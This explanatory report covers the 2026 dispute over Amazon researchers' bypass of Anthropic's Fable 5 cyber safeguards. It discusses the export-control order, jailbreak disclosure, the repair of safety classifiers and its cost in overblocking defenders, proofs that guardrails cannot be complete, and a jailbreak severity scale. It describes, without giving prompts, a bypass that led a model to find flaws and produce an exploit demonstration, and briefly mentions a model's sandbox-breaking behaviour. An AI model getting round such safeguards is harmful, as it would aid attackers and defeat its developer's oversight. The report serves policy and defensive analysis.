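Anthropic received the order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

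Harvard Law Review identifies the order as an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence for a particular item. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even if that person is in California, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and it switched both models off for everyone.

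Lawyers had doubts about this use of export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says it is unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and to mere access to them. Harvard Law Review's essay asks whether a company has exported anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets an answer. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Even some people who favour export controls on advanced AI were puzzled. In The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California points out that the order barred Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing their research.

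On the evening of the order, Anthropic complained that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, but it had also read a written report that it believed was the basis of the order. If the government didn't supply this report, Amazon probably did. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review the paper, writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on the site of her company, Luta Security, that Anthropic shared the paper with her privately and that nobody expected an export control. This suggests that Anthropic had the paper before Friday evening, which fits Fortune's later claim that Amazon gave prompt notice but doesn't prove it. The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, calls the document the White House's report, so how it reached Anthropic is also uncertain.

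### How serious was the finding?

Anthropic tried to answer this by giving the same tasks to other models. In its 30 June post, it says that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI). Every model it tested could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration. The other models it lists are Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic's smallest model), Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

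This is good evidence that the particular outputs in Amazon's report gave little or no uplift. But Anthropic ran the test itself and had a large commercial interest in the result, and its post doesn't give the prompts, the number of attempts or the success rates. Success rates matter because a model that can find a flaw, but does so only once in fifty tries, is much less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time.

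The choice of software also limits what anyone can conclude. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers used open-source code with catalogued flaws and new code that they had planted flaws in. The catalogued flaws may have been in the models' training data. If these targets were easy, many models would do well on them, and we would learn little from the comparison about what Fable 5 could do on harder ones. Amazon's results also don't show that its technique would have worked on harder targets.

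Moussouris co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure and handling, and she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic chose her, but she told The Atlantic that it wasn't paying her. She thinks the researchers asked for defensive help and got it. Defenders need a model that can repair code, explain the repair and write tests for it, and she doesn't think it makes sense to call such help a bypass.

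Moussouris's account differs from Anthropic's in several ways. Anthropic calls the technique a bypass, although one that got only into its classifiers' safety margin. It also says that Fable 5 produced the exploit demonstration, whereas Moussouris says the researchers manually turned the model's output into scripts for testing patches. She said in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* that these scripts could be made, in several stages, into a proof of concept, a short program showing that a flaw is real. Who did that work matters for judging uplift, because a novice could use a finished demonstration but might not be able to build one from the model's output.

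She also wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic now claims to block the specific technique in over 99% of cases, but its new classifier raises more false alarms, which suggests she was right about the harm to defenders.

Moussouris thought she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, but Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, also seems to have known its contents. According to GeekWire, he told the Wall Street Journal that the paper showed Fable 5 finding bugs in at least four programs, which he considered far from dangerous information.

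Many other security professionals objected to the order without having read the paper. On Sunday 14 June, Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief and now at the startup Corridor, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* gives the letter's title as "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* counted more than 40 signatories that evening. Kahn counted about 100 by Monday, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* counted nearly 150 soon afterwards. The signatories included staff of Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia.

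The signatories argued that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits since the previous year, that other available models could do what alarmed the government, and that defenders would lose more than attackers. Stamos, who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that the worry was Fable 5's ability to write proofs of concept. He said that only the Mythos models could turn these into fully autonomous attacks, and that Amazon was not claiming to have done this.

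The long list of names shows how widely security professionals shared this view, but it adds little evidence about the paper. The signatories also went further than Anthropic's defence when they wrote that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model, and that Fable 5 is safe because its safeguards hold that ability back.

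### What was the administration's case?

Officials have mostly explained the order anonymously. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" about the release. The source said the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. An official similarly told The Information that the directive was specific to Anthropic's response (*Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*). By these accounts, the government objected to the company's reaction at least as much as to the jailbreak.

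This view has some merit. Anthropic had repeatedly said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 differed from them only in its safeguards. An official who learned on Thursday that researchers had got past those safeguards could not know by Friday how much further the technique would go. Pausing Fable 5 for a few days while both sides checked would have been a modest precaution.

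The order that followed is harder to defend. It applied until further notice, and Lutnick gave no reasons that might have helped Anthropic work out what to change. It also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use and already had fewer safeguards, so a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was little reason to take Mythos 5 away from those partners.

Some of the other reported reasons are weaker or impossible to check. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Prior use by attackers would have been a strong reason to hurry, as it is with a software flaw. But Semafor couldn't establish what evidence there was, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised the subject. Kahn cites an Axios source who suggested that Anthropic had made matters worse by consulting Moussouris, whom the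 administration viewed as a "radical Democrat", but her politics have no bearing on whether she read the paper correctly.

The fullest statement on the record came a month later, at a House hearing in July reported by S&P Global (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged elsewhere in the department and pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and said no such review was required.

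It is unknown whether CAISI examined Amazon's finding before the order went out. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, it's hard to see why the original safeguards justified an emergency order.

### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Sacks wrote that weekend that the matter should be easy to resolve and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". According to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter the same day. On Thursday 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a shared way of judging how dangerous a jailbreak is. In a letter to the Commerce Department dated that Thursday, the Office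 of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called the order a significant new use of export control powers that raised important questions for the whole US AI industry.

Mythos 5 came back first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes Lutnick as citing "significant progress" in the negotiations.

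The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop. On 1 July, after almost 19 days offline, Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own products, with the cloud providers to follow. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

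### Did anyone follow the steps of coordinated disclosure?

| Step | What happened | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Report privately to whoever can fix the flaw | Amazon "promptly notified" Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan | Probably |
| Acknowledge the report | No public evidence of a reply | Unknown |
| Check the finding | Anthropic reviewed a demonstration by 12 June and compared other models | Yes |
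| Agree on a timetable | No known agreement between Amazon and Anthropic; the government allowed 90 minutes | Apparently not |
| Keep the finding private until a fix is ready | Amazon told the government within two days of the release | No |
| Bring in a neutral coordinator if the parties disagree | Anthropic chose a reviewer, and the government made the decision | No |
| Release a fix | Anthropic put a new classifier in place before Fable 5 returned | Yes |
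| Let the reporter check the fix | CAISI tested the new safeguards; no public evidence that Amazon did | Unknown |
| Publish a technical account | Anthropic published a summary; Amazon apparently published nothing | Partly |

There was probably no need to alert maintainers, since the researchers had used catalogued and deliberately planted flaws.

Telling the government so early was the clearest departure from software custom. Amazon might have a better excuse if the government had asked for the tests, as Politico's source implies, because it could hardly have withheld results the government was waiting for. But if Jassy mentioned the jailbreak unprompted on a call about something else, Amazon broke the embargo before Anthropic could reasonably have fixed anything.

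Anthropic also showed the paper to someone outside the dispute, and Moussouris then published a description of the method more than two weeks before the new classifier was in use. This probably did little harm, because Fable 5 was offline and nobody could try the method on it. Anthropic also said that other public models would find the same flaws without a bypass.

A neutral coordinator might have helped most, because Amazon, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the finding was, and no one all three trusted was available to reproduce it. Axios reported at the time that a clearinghouse the government was setting up under a recent executive order would probably sort through jailbreak reports, but it wasn't ready in June. Without the paper, outside experts still can't rerun Amazon's tests, repeat Anthropic's comparison on the same code, or find out whether Fable 5 or the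 researchers did most of the work on the exploit.

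## Why can a finding about a model not be handled exactly like a software flaw?

Anthropic had a fix for Fable 5 ready 18 days after the export control order, well within the deadlines that software researchers usually set. A software patch corrects a mistake and ideally leaves everything else working as before, but Anthropic's fix was to train a filter to block more requests, including some from the defenders it wanted to help.

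Software disclosure depends on four assumptions: a flaw has an owner, the owner can reproduce it, a fix is possible, and users can install it. All four are less reliable for AI models, especially the assumption that a fix is possible.

### Repairing the filter instead of the model

Fable 5 finds security flaws with the same skills it uses to debug code. Fortune (2026) explained that the model had to find the vulnerabilities to repair them, so an attacker could use the same process to spot weak points. If a developer removed that skill, the model would be worse at programming.

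A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and update the safety classifier that screens its conversations. A classifier learns from examples of what to block and allow, so the developer can add examples of the reported technique and retrain it. Anthropic has described a two-stage design in which a small classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger, more accurate one. The first stage can raise many false alarms because the second can correct them before the user gets a refusal.

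Someone still has to decide what the classifier should block. For Fable 5, Anthropic set a different treatment for each of its four categories of request:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, hiding from antivirus software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
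| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, repairing simple or known flaws, reading logs | Allow; any block is probably a false alarm |

Defenders also use some of the techniques in the first row, but Anthropic thinks attackers gain far more from them. Finding flaws appears in both the second and third rows, and which row applies depends on what other models can do. A request can therefore move from high risk to low risk when a competitor releases a better model, even though neither Fable 5 nor the request has changed.

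A classifier can't reliably tell which row a request belongs in, so Anthropic uses a safety margin. The margin covers much of the third row and some of the fourth, and Anthropic made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Even so, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, all of Fable 5's safeguards together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch.

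The margin also limits the damage from a weak jailbreak. A user with a weak jailbreak gets only answers that Anthropic would have preferred to allow anyway, and getting answers to the dangerous requests takes a much better one. Anthropic says that Amazon's technique worked only on requests within the margin.

It is harder to say what counts as a flaw in a model than in ordinary software. If a web server lets a stranger take control of the machine, everyone agrees that something is wrong. Whether it is a flaw for a model to help repair insecure code depends on what the developer has decided to allow, and the developer can change that decision.

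### What did the repair cost?

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it gives little idea of how well the classifier handles variations. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that CAISI independently verified the 99%, but Anthropic doesn't say so in its own post.

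Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives the best outside evidence of the lost performance. Mercor ran its APEX benchmarks on Fable 5 before and after the model's return. After its return, the model solved 54.8% of software engineering tasks on the first try, roughly 10 points fewer than in June. Almost all of the drop came from tasks that require finding the cause of a fault from a running system's records, where its score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Its score for connecting software components fell by only 2 points, and its score on professional-services work barely changed.

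Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which sends blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. That seems likely, since diagnosing a fault looks much like hunting for a weakness, but Mercor doesn't report how often the classifier blocked a request. Fable 5 still scored 9.5 points higher than Opus 4.8.

The drop fits a warning Katie Moussouris gave in a June post for Luta Security, that nobody could fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. She argued in a July post for the company, *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, that events had proved her right. She added that the organisations most in need of help are the least likely to qualify for access to Mythos.

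She was right about the cost, at least at first. Whether she was right that the behaviour can't be fixed depends on what "fixed" means. Anthropic blocked the technique, if its figure is accurate, but it didn't find a way to block attackers without also blocking defenders.

The safeguards then began to interrupt users less often. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early tests of Fable 5.2 in November showed 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than 5.1. The two measurements aren't quite comparable, but if they were, only about a sixth of the original blocks would remain. Anthropic says the safeguards in 5.2 are as robust as those in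 5.1, but these are all its own figures.

Part of the September improvement came from a change in the rules. Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, though the safeguards still redirect requests to write exploits, run penetration tests or scan compiled programs. Much of what alarmed officials in June was therefore allowed by September. This supports Moussouris's view that finding flaws is mostly defensive work, though Amazon's report also included one demonstration of an exploit, and Anthropic still doesn't let Fable write those.

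### Can any set of guardrails be complete?

Even a good classifier may miss the next technique. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that some technique will always get through. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a 1931 result showing that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. The preprint (Vassilev, 2025) gives the proof.

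Vassilev starts with a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it, and a policy that forbids certain prompts. He assumes that prompts can be any length and computing power is unlimited. There are then infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make another by adding harmless text to an existing one.

The rest of the proof follows an argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. For a given number *n*, a prompt is "complex" if no program of *n* bits or fewer can print it. Only finitely many programs are that short, and each prints at most one prompt, so infinitely many forbidden prompts must be complex. If the checker could verify that a particular prompt is complex, someone could write a program that goes through every forbidden prompt and every possible proof until the checker accepts a proof that a prompt is complex, then prints that prompt.

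This program needs only a fixed amount of code and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. If *n* is large enough, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it prints a prompt that, by definition, no program that short can print. This contradiction means the checker can never verify that a forbidden prompt is complex, although infinitely many are.

Vassilev concludes that, for any policy, some adversarial prompts will get past it. This goes beyond what the proof shows. The checker in the proof fails to verify a statement about how long a program must be to print a prompt, but a classifier doesn't need to know that to recognise the prompt as dangerous. A filter that refused every prompt would be useless, but no adversarial prompt could get past it. The conclusion is very plausible, but the long record of successful jailbreaks probably supports it better than the proof does.

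Real models accept only prompts of limited length, so in principle a filter could list every forbidden one. Vassilev replies that Earth doesn't have enough resources to go through them all, and offers a second theorem for this case. The theorem's proof has a gap, because if short programs can print every forbidden prompt, none of those prompts is complex, and a checker that fails to verify that one is complex has made no error.

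*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a related result about guardrails that screen the programs an AI agent tries to run. Except in trivial cases, no algorithm can block all dangerous programs and no harmless ones, and a finite blacklist will always miss some dangerous programs. The theorem allows a guardrail that blocks every dangerous program along with some harmless ones. Anthropic moves in that direction when it enlarges the safety margin.

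None of these theorems shows what resources an attacker needs to find a jailbreak. Vassilev points out that his proof doesn't tell attackers how to find one, and that new rules make their task harder because old prompts may stop working. In an interview published by NIST, he recommends that developers keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against them and prepare to recover quickly when one succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new jailbreak take more resources than attackers have.

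Only testing can show whether a developer is close to that. The FAR.AI tests found that universal jailbreaks were much harder to develop for some leading models than for others, yet Vassilev's conclusion applies to all of them. Testers failed to find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 before its release, which is decent evidence that one is hard to develop but can't show that none exists.

Resilient Cyber compares jailbreaks to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which an intruder slips database commands into ordinary input. Programmers can fix any one instance but have never eliminated the category. The comparison seems fair, except that requests in English lack the strict grammar of database commands. A developer that closes a jailbreak report has therefore made one technique less likely to work, and the report should state by how much.

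### How many attempts, and on which version?

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a detailed answer on the next. A report that a technique "works" is therefore incomplete without its success rate.

Suppose a technique succeeds in 5% of attempts. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so a researcher who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of at least one success. If she sends the developer only a successful transcript, the developer may also try 20 times, see no successes, and reject a correct report. The developer would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the technique work at least once.

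If a technique succeeds once in 20 attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A technique that works 25% of the time is a serious problem, but one that works 0.1% of the time may not be worth an attacker's effort.

These calculations assume independent attempts. A classifier may respond to an identical prompt the same way every time, in which case repeating it adds little. If the researcher rewords the prompt each time, she is testing several techniques and should count them separately. She also has to decide what counts as a success before she starts, since a vague answer and a working exploit are very different results.

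The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's "over 99%" figure. If 1 attempt in 100 got through and the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Anthropic says that answer wouldn't be very useful. A user account that triggers a classifier 99 times should also attract attention.

A model or its safeguards may also change between the researcher's test and the developer's. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an individual's test of how often Fable 5 refused harmless academic questions, warns that the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers and may change while the model stays the same. Its results therefore describe the system only at the time of the test. The tester recorded the exact model identifier and the version of the software used to reach it, and ran the questions on Opus 4.8 for comparison.

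The name "Fable 5" has already referred to several different systems. The June and July versions scored about 10 points apart on Mercor's software tasks. Anthropic also changed the biology safeguards in August, and harmless elementary biology and medical questions now trigger them 85% less often than at launch.

Some safeguards were invisible to users at first. Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised for using hidden safeguards on a category of requests outside cybersecurity and biology (quoted in Willison, 2026). It promised to show users when those safeguards sent a request to Opus 4.8. While the safeguards were hidden, a tester could have mistaken their effect for the model's own behaviour.

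A researcher who finds a flaw in a web server can keep a copy of that version and repeat her test years later. She can't do this with a hosted model, because the old version may suddenly become unavailable. Her report therefore needs the date and time of each test, the model identifier, the settings, the number of attempts and successes, and which model actually answered. Without these details, a developer that fails to reproduce the finding can't tell whether the researcher was wrong, the technique is unreliable, or a recent update has already blocked it.

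### Several owners, and copies that nobody can recall

A bypass of one developer's model may also work on others. Vassilev told NIST that when hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it soon afterwards in another system that shares it. Models are quite likely to share weaknesses if they are trained on similar text and their safeguards depend on similar judgements about intent. But Vassilev's remark is one expert's general observation, and we can't infer from it how often a particular technique will carry over.

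The Fable 5 case is weaker evidence of this than it appears. Anthropic's comparison with eight other models, like the argument in the security experts' open letter, was about what the models can do. If another model finds the same flaw when asked directly, there was no safeguard to bypass, so the test doesn't show whether Amazon's technique would have got past a competitor's classifier. A researcher who wants to claim that a jailbreak transfers should first show that the second model refuses the direct request.

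Many companies also shared responsibility for fixing Spectre and Meltdown, but the chipmakers and software companies could plan their fixes around shared hardware. Each AI developer has its own classifiers and rules about what to block. Anthropic's new classifier does not protect OpenAI's users, and OpenAI might reasonably decide to allow the same behaviour.

Open-weight models are even harder to fix. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and some developers publish them so that anyone can download the model and run it. A developer can add a classifier to its own hosted version, but a person running a private copy can leave the classifier out. Publishing a safer version later doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

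Old software has a similar problem, since some people never install patches. But someone who runs an old web server is usually putting herself at risk, so she has a reason to update, while an attacker who runs an old open-weight model wants to keep it unchanged. Moussouris expects many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months. If her forecast is right, repairs to hosted models will protect less and less.

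### What this means for deadlines

A developer can change a hosted model for every user at once, which is a good argument for shorter deadlines than for software flaws. Anthropic changed its hidden safeguards within days of the launch, trained the new cyber classifier in under three weeks, and promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. A 90-day embargo would be hard to justify for a narrow bypass of a single hosted model.

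The speed of the Fable 5 repair may not be typical, though. Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to hurry because its newest product was offline, and it also had time to work without leaving users of a live model exposed. Mercor's results suggest that the quick repair blocked too much. A very short deadline encourages a developer to overblock, so it may protect people from attackers by also withholding help from defenders.

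The usual rule of publishing after a fix also needs a different test of whether a model has been fixed. A researcher and a developer could agree on a maximum success rate for the reported technique and on how to measure it. They would need about 300 independent attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the technique now works less than 1% of the time. The developer might instead decide to allow the behaviour, as Anthropic did with searching source code. The developer would then have little ground for asking the researcher to keep the behaviour secret, by Project Zero's reasoning about bugs that a vendor won't fix.

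When a jailbreak works on several hosted models, some users remain unprotected until the last developer has fixed it, and a researcher who publishes as soon as the first developer has done so exposes users of the other models. When a model's weights have been openly released, no disclosure deadline can make the existing copies safe. Delaying publication then helps only if someone else can use the time, such as a maintainer patching the flaws that the model can find.

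## How can the severity of a finding be judged?

How long a finding should be embargoed and how urgently it should be repaired both depend on how much it would help an attacker. In June 2026, the people arguing about Fable 5 had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic called Amazon's technique narrow, while officials called it a national security threat. Anthropic later wrote that there was no common standard for developers to decide what to repair first or for governments to decide when to act. Software security has for years used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), in July, and the Frontier Model Forum published its own in November.

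Both scales need evidence of uplift, and that evidence comes from comparisons.

### Comparing the model with the alternatives

Suppose a researcher has a jailbreak that gets a hosted model to look for unreported errors in web servers. To find out whether the jailbreak gives attackers uplift, she should give the same task to the jailbroken model, weaker models, ordinary security tools and people working without AI. The code, time limit and definition of success should be the same for each.

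The easiest comparison is with a weaker model. If an older model finds the same errors when asked directly, an attacker doesn't need the jailbreak to find them. Anthropic used this reasoning when it gave Amazon's tasks to eight other models. But easy tasks don't distinguish between models, so the researcher also needs some that the weaker model fails. Failures can mislead too, because the weaker model might have succeeded with a better prompt or more attempts, so she should put at least as much effort into the weaker model as into the one she is testing.

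She should also try the tested model without the jailbreak. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so an ordinary user may still get Opus 4.8's answer. For that user, the jailbreak adds only the help that Fable 5's answer gives beyond Opus 4.8's.

Ordinary tools include scanners, which check software for known flaws, and fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks. If a scanner already detects an error, the model adds little by finding it. If the scanner misses the error, that is weaker evidence of uplift, because a competent attacker would also look by hand. The researcher also has to record which errors each model and tool found, because totals alone may not show what the jailbreak added. Suppose the jailbroken model finds 40 errors, and of those 40, a weaker model finds 30 and a scanner finds 20. The scanner may have found all ten that the weaker model missed,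 or none of them, so the jailbreak contributed anywhere from zero to ten errors.

None of these tests shows whether a person could use the output. A novice may not know how to run a correct exploit, while an expert may get useful help from a half-finished one. To find out whether people can use the output, researchers need an experiment with people, such as the randomised RAND trial that Aguirre and colleagues reported.

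That trial had only 157 participants, too few to give many clear answers. If 20% of novices could finish a task unaided and 38% could with AI, researchers would need about 100 novices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They would need about 1,600 experts in each group to detect a rise from 50% to 55%. A small trial that finds no effect is therefore poor evidence that a model is harmless, and a developer can't run a large trial each time somebody reports a jailbreak.

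Records of misuse cover real attackers, who are hard to recruit for a trial. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) describes Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% had used it to help them move through a network they had already entered. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

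The rise is consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous, but the study has no comparison group, so it can't show what the same people would have done without AI. It also covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught and could study in detail, and changes in which attackers met those conditions could explain part of the rise. The finding about skill is more useful for judging severity. The least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques is a poor guide to an attacker's skill, presumably because the model supplied much of the knowledge.

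### How the CJS scale works

Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first two cover what the jailbreak gives an attacker, and the other two how quickly it could become a real problem.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Available tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
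| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | The effort needed to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

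Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, so a jailbreak that helps only novices scores lower than one that speeds up experts. Ease of weaponization concerns skill in handling language models. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, explains it as the difference between a jailbreak that takes an expert and one that somebody can build into a reliable tool. A technique that produces expert-level exploits but that only a very patient prompter can use would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

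Unreliability can lower the score in two ways. If many of the model's outputs are wrong and an expert has to pick out the good ones, capability gain falls, because the attacker still has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace. If the technique needs many retries to get past the model's safeguards, ease of weaponization falls.

Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: None or Informational (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). It published the table of levels as an image. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that a total of 0 is informational and the highest totals are critical, but doesn't give the cut-offs in between. Mitchell also reports that Anthropic's examples include a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive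 tasks, rated CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of SQL injection of the sort common in tutorials, rated CJS-0.

Two rules modify the sum. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique may be. Otherwise the calculated level is a floor, which judgement can raise but not lower. Anthropic lists three possible reasons for raising it:

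- The technique has produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
- Nobody can block the technique soon.
- It combines with other unrepaired findings to create a materially worse risk.

Anthropic doesn't say whether judgement can still raise a finding's severity after the zero rule has ended the scoring. It probably should be able to, since a technique that is useless alone might complete a dangerous combination.

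The one-way rule makes it harder for a developer to downplay an embarrassing result after it has scored the axes. A developer that wants a lower severity level has to argue for it during scoring, most obviously on the capability axis, because a zero there makes the other three scores irrelevant.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores is reasonable on such a scale, because if each extra point on an axis multiplies the danger by some factor, adding the points is the same as multiplying the factors. But a sum also lets a high score on one axis offset a low score on another. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A public trick that gives attackers a small advantage might score 1 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 12. An expert-level jailbreak that works on every kind of attack, but took a specialist months to find, might score 4 +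 4 + 4 + 0 = 12. Most people would worry more about the jailbreak. Anthropic could use its judgement to raise the jailbreak's level, but it couldn't lower the trick's.

### Log4Shell, then and now

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbroken model that finds the flaw in December 2021 scores high on capability gain, because nothing else could find it then.

If the technique finds only that one flaw, breadth is 0, and the total may be lower than seems right for the danger. Judgement could correct this, because the first of Anthropic's reasons for raising a level is a critical, hard-to-find flaw in software that runs almost everywhere.

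If someone uses the same jailbreak today, capability gain is 0, so scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. The rating would be the same even if the technique were public and worked on the first try.

A CJS level needs a date because a technique can fall from Critical to Informational when other tools catch up, even if nobody has repaired anything. The floor doesn't prevent this, as long as it limits judgement within one assessment and a later assessment can start from a new baseline.

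In principle, the baseline can also fall. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which announced FAR.AI's tests of four models, proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards consisting of defences that leading developers already use. If every developer met it, attackers would have fewer poorly guarded models to use, so a jailbreak of a well-guarded one would add more to what they could already do. Open-weight models that people have already downloaded limit this effect.

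### Scoring the Amazon finding twice

Amazon's technique received no official CJS rating in June because the scale didn't exist yet. Scoring it now shows where the two sides disagreed. The administration never published a technical case, so its column below is based on the assumption that the bypass gave access to some of the abilities Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5, which would have justified the order.

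| Axis | On Anthropic's account | On the administration's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit | High, because the bypass reached Mythos-level abilities |
| Breadth | Low, because it unblocked one kind of routine task | Higher, because the same approach might work on other tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | Fairly high, because the prompting was simple and the model wrote a demonstration | Fairly high, for the same reasons |
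| Discoverability | Low, if only Amazon had the technique and kept it confidential | High, if a China-linked group had already used it |
| Result | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

Katie Moussouris's account would lower the score for ease, because she says that people, not the model, turned the output into scripts. It wouldn't change the result in Anthropic's column, where the capability gain is zero and so the simplicity of the prompt and the speed with which Amazon's team found it have no effect.

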